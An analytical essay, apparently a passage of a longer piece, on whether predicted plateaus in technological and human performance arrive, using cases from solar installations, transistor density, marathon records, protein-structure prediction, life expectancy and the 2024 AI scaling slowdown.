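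If performance approaches a physical limit gradually, as a logistic curve does, the slowdown should be visible in advance. Crop yields are the closest example here to a quantity nearing its own ceiling, yet even their growth ended with little warning. Grassini and colleagues tried six shapes, including a smooth bend, but never chose the bend as their final model. It came close for Dutch wheat and Italian maize, but a straight line that suddenly stops rising fit as well with fewer constants. Variation in the weather may have hidden a gentle bend. Either way, someone fitting a logistic curve in 1990 would have had little evidence to work with.

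The past curve usually shows no sign of a coming slowdown when the cause is that inputs stop growing or customers lose interest, because spending on the technology was still producing the usual improvement until then. A forecaster has to look at budgets, construction plans and what buyers pay for.

The chip industry shows how extrapolating a second curve, in this case power consumption, can help predict when progress will slow. Borkar's projection that power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to 2,000 in 2010 implies growth of about 31% a year. Borkar considered 100 to 200 watts realistic, and at that growth rate chips would have passed 200 watts in early 2002, two years before Intel gave up on faster clocks. The power curve therefore predicted the timing of the slowdown quite well, but it could not show which improvement chipmakers would sacrifice. Borkar had suggested limiting power by making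 chips smaller.

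## Cases in which an expected plateau did not arrive

Borkar was right that heat would force chipmakers to change their approach. But many other forecasters have predicted limits that a technology then passed, sometimes within a few years. Some fitted a ceiling to past data or argued from physics, while others seem to have assumed that such fast growth had to stop soon.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. For many years, its main scenario had annual solar installations staying close to their current level. According to Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, each edition raised the starting point to match the latest figure and then continued with another flat line. These are some of the projections, in gigawatts (GW) of new capacity a year:

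| Edition | Projection | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | All renewables: 144 until 2040 | 800 in 2025 |
| 2018 | Solar: falling to 90 by 2035 | At least 605 in 2025 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Solar: peaking at 657 in 2040 | At least 605 in 2025 |
| 2025 | Solar: averaging 540 to 650 until 2035 | About 550 expected in 2026 |

The trade press noticed the pattern early, for example in pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015) and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Estimates of new PV capacity in 2025 range from 605 GW in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) to 664 GW in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). Both figures are more than six times the 2018 edition's projection for 2035.

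Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* reports the agency's defence that the Outlook does not make forecasts. Its main scenario worked out what would happen if governments kept roughly the policies they had. Koomey finds this inconsistent. If policy caused the past growth, keeping the same policies should have kept solar growing. Constant annual installations would also have made panels much cheaper. The world had about 500 GW of solar at the end of 2018, and adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would have brought that to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings. At the historical saving of 20% to 25% per doubling, costs would have fallen by 40% to 49%, and it is hard to see why buyers would not have installed more each year. Koomey suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar a grid could take.

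The IEA expects annual installations to finally fall in 2026, to 547 GW from a revised 634 GW in 2025, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). China, which built over 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, had replaced fixed tariffs with auctions and market prices, and its installations dropped by 55% in the first nine months of the year, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). That comparison exaggerates the change, because developers had rushed to finish projects before the new rules took effect in June 2025.

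This time the optimistic solar forecasts were too high. In early 2025 the research company BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of installations in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By the end of November it had cut that to 556 GW. In a column for pv magazine, researchers at LUT University in Finland, who had documented the IEA's underestimates back to 1993, predicted a market of 1,000 GW a year by 2030 at the latest. BloombergNEF and the IEA now expect about 650 GW in 2030. Jenny Chase of BloombergNEF blames saturation, saying that electricity is becoming almost worthless in sunny hours, in an interview quoted in Energy Security Freedom's *Renewables Only Make Reliable Coal, Gas, and Nuclear More Costly* (2026), a post hostile to renewable power.

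A forecast of flat annual installations may therefore be about right for the next few years, but that doesn't vindicate the earlier flat forecasts, since few countries had too much midday power in 2015. Total solar capacity also keeps growing when annual installations are flat. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports an IEA forecast of 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031, which would more than double the world's total. If the old experience curve held, panels would get about a quarter cheaper over that period, even with annual installations flat.

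### Transistor density

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for almost as long as the law has existed. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated how small a transistor could get before its insulating layer broke down or current leaked through it. They concluded that a chip might hold 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 8.14 square centimetres, about 100 times the density of their upper estimate. Their calculation was sound for the transistors of the time, but engineers later lowered the voltage, changed the insulating material and wrapped the control electrode around a raised fin of silicon.

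In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* that transistors were approaching limits that no one knew how to overcome. Transistor density kept rising for another two decades. Robert Colwell, then at the US defence research agency DARPA, said in 2013 that Moore's law would end between 2020 and 2022.

Colwell's prediction has been fairly accurate. According to the chipmaker TSMC, a typical chip became about 1.3 times as dense between its 2020 process and the next full generation, and the process it brought into production in late 2025 is 1.15 times as dense as that generation. Density therefore reached about 1.5 times its 2020 level in five years, whereas doubling every two years would have brought it to 5.7 times. Memory cells hardly shrank between the first two of those processes.

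There is still little sign of this slowdown in the number of transistors per product. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100, because Nvidia joined two large chips, each with only 30% more transistors than an H100. Moore's 1965 article was about minimizing the cost per component, and by that measure the slowdown probably came earlier, since several industry estimates show the cost per transistor barely falling after about 2012.

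### Running records

In 2008 Geoffroy Berthelot and colleagues fitted limits to 3,263 world records in Olympic sports. They modeled each record as approaching its limit exponentially, with a new curve starting whenever the pace of improvement changed. They estimated that the records had stood at 75% of their limits in 1896 and at 99% in 2007. If conditions stayed the same, they predicted, half of all records would improve by no more than 0.05% by 2027.

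When the men's marathon record was 2:04:26, a 0.05% improvement would have been less than four seconds. Sabastian Sawe of Kenya ran 1:59:30 in London on 26 April 2026 (Connor, *Sawe smashes 2-hour mark setting record at London Marathon*, 2026), an improvement of 4%, or 80 times as much. The marathon alone cannot refute a claim about half of all records, and others have barely improved. The men's 1,500 metres record from 1998 still stood in 2025.

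But conditions had changed. In 2016 elite runners began racing in shoes with a stiff carbon-fibre plate and thick, springy foam. Laboratory tests of an early Nike model found that runners used about 4% less energy at the same speed. *How has the men's marathon world record evolved* (Inshorts, 2026) lists the record as 2:04:55 in 2003 and 2:02:57 by 2014, a fall of about 11 seconds a year. From 2014 to 2026 it fell by about 18 seconds a year. A straight line through the earlier period would have predicted 2:00:53 for the London race, which is too slow but far closer than a limit just below 2:04:26.

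The shoes probably do not explain everything. To Vima (2026) credits training as well as technology. In London, two men broke two hours and the third also beat the old record (Macao News, *Sabastian Sawe makes history with record run at London Marathon 2026*, 2026). This suggests that they shared some advantage, such as the course, the pace or the weather. The men's winning time in October at the Chicago Marathon, another fast race, was 2:01:09 (World Athletics, *Feysa and Kipruto triumph in swift Chicago races*, 2026).

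A forecast from physiology did better than the fitted limits. In 1991, when the marathon record was 2:06:50, Michael Joyner combined the best laboratory measurements of oxygen uptake, the share of it that a runner can sustain, and running economy (how little oxygen a runner uses at a given speed), and calculated a limit of 1:57:58. Joyner didn't foresee the new racing shoes, but they mainly improve running economy, so his method could be used to estimate their possible effect on the limit. A fitted curve can't be used this way because it has no term for economy. In a 2019 statistical study, Simon Angus had data from the first years of these shoes, yet he estimated only a one in ten chance of an official time under two hours by May 2032.

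### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested, every two years, how well researchers can predict the shape from the sequence. Contestants work on proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids placed within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 15%, 30%, 50% and 65% scores 40.

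In contests to predict protein structures, the hardest category was proteins with no known relative to copy from. The winning groups' median scores in this category stayed around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. In 2018 the first version of AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, raised the median to just under 60, and in 2020 the second version reached 87. The biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

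While the main score was flat, researchers were getting better at one step of prediction, identifying which positions in a protein touch. When two positions touch, a mutation at one often goes with a mutation at the other, so researchers can guess at contacts by comparing thousands of related sequences. The best groups' precision in predicting contacts rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, as sequence databases grew and researchers brought in neural networks. The main score rose later because a few correct contacts among many wrong ones do little to determine the overall shape. Contact precision in 2016 gave good reason to expect better structures, though probably not a score of 87 within four years.

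The difficulty of the proteins varies between contests, so small changes in the score were never strong evidence of a change in performance. The jumps in 2018 and 2020 were far too large to be explained by differences in difficulty.

### Life expectancy

In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. Women in New Zealand already had a higher life expectancy than that. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel collected such limits in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) and found that populations had exceeded them an average of five years after publication. The highest national life expectancy for women had risen in nearly a straight line since 1840, from 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan, a gain of 0.243 years, or almost three months, per year.

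A rule about death rates shows how demanding that is. Among adults, the chance of dying rises by roughly 10% with each year of age, so

death rate at age x = A·e^(0.1x)

Lowering death rates by 2.4% at every age has the same effect as making everyone 0.243 years younger, because e^(−0.1 × 0.243) = 0.976. A country with few childhood deaths must therefore cut adult death rates by about 2.4% every year to stay on the trend line. Much of the gain in the 19th century came from saving infants, each of whom added decades to the total years lived, and a country cannot repeat that gain once few infants die.

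Life expectancy for Japanese women has not kept up with the extrapolated line. It rose from 84.6 years in 2000 to 87.4 in 2019, a gain of 0.15 a year, and was 87.1 in 2024, when the line would have reached 90.4. Women in Hong Kong live about a year longer than women in Japan, so the record is still about two years below the line. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) examined the longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019 and found that gains had slowed. They argued that, unless medicine can slow ageing itself, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

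In 1990 Olshansky and two colleagues proposed one of the broken limits when they wrote that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years on average. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. His newer claim that gains are slowing has much better support, but slower gains are compatible with a ceiling just above the present level, one far above it, or none.

### The AI plateau of 2024

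In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. Many readers concluded that AI progress was ending.

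The reports were right about Orion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and withdrew it from its API within five months, because it was expensive and newer models did as well or better on many tasks. But the scaling laws had not failed. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5 at roughly ten times the compute of GPT-4, much less than the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so people should have expected a smaller improvement. Data was also a problem, because under the Chinchilla rule ten times the compute calls for about three times the text, and companies had already used much of the good text on the internet.

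OpenAI's log-perplexity chart is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which supports the claim that progress in pre-training had slowed. The later large improvement with GPT-6.2 shows that the slowdown was temporary.

Other kinds of training had meanwhile become the main source of progress. OpenAI had released the reasoning model o1-preview two months before the reports of a slowdown, and some of those reports described this approach as the companies' way around the problem. METR's time horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months after the reports, to around 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Statistical tests also found an acceleration on three of four measures, though Epoch AI cautions that the measures lean towards programming and mathematics.

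Marcus, who had long argued that larger models alone would not be enough, considers this a vindication. He says that much of the recent progress probably comes from adding tools such as code interpreters and checking programs, and is therefore weak evidence about whether scaling still works. This is a fair point about causes, and anyone who forecast that pre-training alone would keep delivering the old gains through 2025 was wrong. But the people using the graph mostly want to know what AI systems will be able to do, so it doesn't matter to them whether a gain came from a larger network or a better tool. GPT-6.2's lower loss also suggests that tools do not explain all of the recent progress.

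Marcus compares extending the trend to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. Billions of people have grown up, so everyone knows that babies stop growing, but nobody has seen an AI industry mature. The comparison shows that the doubling must end eventually, which few people dispute, but not whether the end is near.

### Are long trends chains of S-curves?

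The shift from pre-training to reasoning fits a popular theory of technological progress that Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, set out in *Innovation* (1986). In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. Its replacement starts out worse, overtakes it and follows its own S-curve. If replacements arrive regularly, the best available performance can rise exponentially even though each technology levels off. Aircraft engines are a standard example.

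In this theory, the long trend depends on when new technologies arrive. If each technology brings a tenfold improvement, performance doubles every two years only if a new one arrives every 6.6 years. If one arrives five years late, performance stays flat for those five years and then remains a factor of 5.7 below the old trend, even if growth returns to its former rate.

*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) tested the S-curve theory on 14 technologies for computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. The performance of most stayed level for years, improved sharply and then stopped improving again, rather than following a single S-curve. New technologies did not always start out worse than old ones, and the curves of two rivals could cross several times or never. The paper also criticized earlier work for partly defining technologies by their S-curves,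 which makes the theory true by definition. Anyone can divide a long record into S-curves afterwards by starting a new curve at each acceleration.

The sample is small, with only fourteen technologies from a few related markets, and the best product on sale will always improve in steps because nothing changes until a company releases a better one. But waits of several years are longer than ordinary product cycles, and the search models from manufacturing predict such waits when one part that is hard to improve holds back a whole design. These waits also mean that a few flat years are poor evidence of a limit. Under the S-curve theory, the protein scores of 2016 implied that the existing methods were exhausted, but the scores rose sharply two years later.

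Solar power doesn't fit the theory well either. Crystalline silicon has supplied most of the market for decades, and rivals such as thin-film cells never overtook it. Prices fell over the long run through thousands of improvements to the same basic product, rather than through a series of new technologies replacing one another.

### Why the famous cases give no base rate

Forecasters on both sides argue from lists of examples. Alongside the IEA's solar projections and the fitted ceiling on AI time horizons, Astral Codex Ten cites United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off. Opponents can answer with Concorde and the 10 GHz processor, as cases where progress did stall. Counting these cases does not reliably estimate the chance that a plateau forecast is wrong.

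A count of these cases would mostly measure which stories people retell. Writers remember failed plateau forecasts because they are embarrassing, but a correct forecast that some dull industry would stop improving makes a poor anecdote. Suppose that 60 out of 100 plateau forecasts come true, and that writers remember half of the 40 failures but only one in 20 of the successes. Readers will hear of 20 failures and 3 successes, and would put the failure rate at 87% when it is really 40%. Lists of absurd extrapolations have the opposite bias.

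It is unclear what counts as a case. The IEA's error could be one case or about twenty, since the agency repeated the same flat forecast every year. Moore's law is evidence of continued improvement if the measure is transistors per product, but of a plateau if it is clock speed or, since about 2020, density. Oeppen and Vaupel's linear extrapolation looked very successful in 2002 and looks much less impressive now.

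A reliable estimate of how often expected plateaus arrive would need a list of trends chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, a fixed definition of a plateau and a fixed date for checking. Farmer and Lafond's collection of price histories comes closest, but it over-represents successful technologies. Changing the checking date alone can change whether a forecast of a plateau counts as correct. Astral Codex Ten says that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, but the industry group SolarPower Europe reports that annual installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. If installations stay near 600 GW a year until 2031, as the IEA now expects, its latest forecast of a plateau will count as correct.
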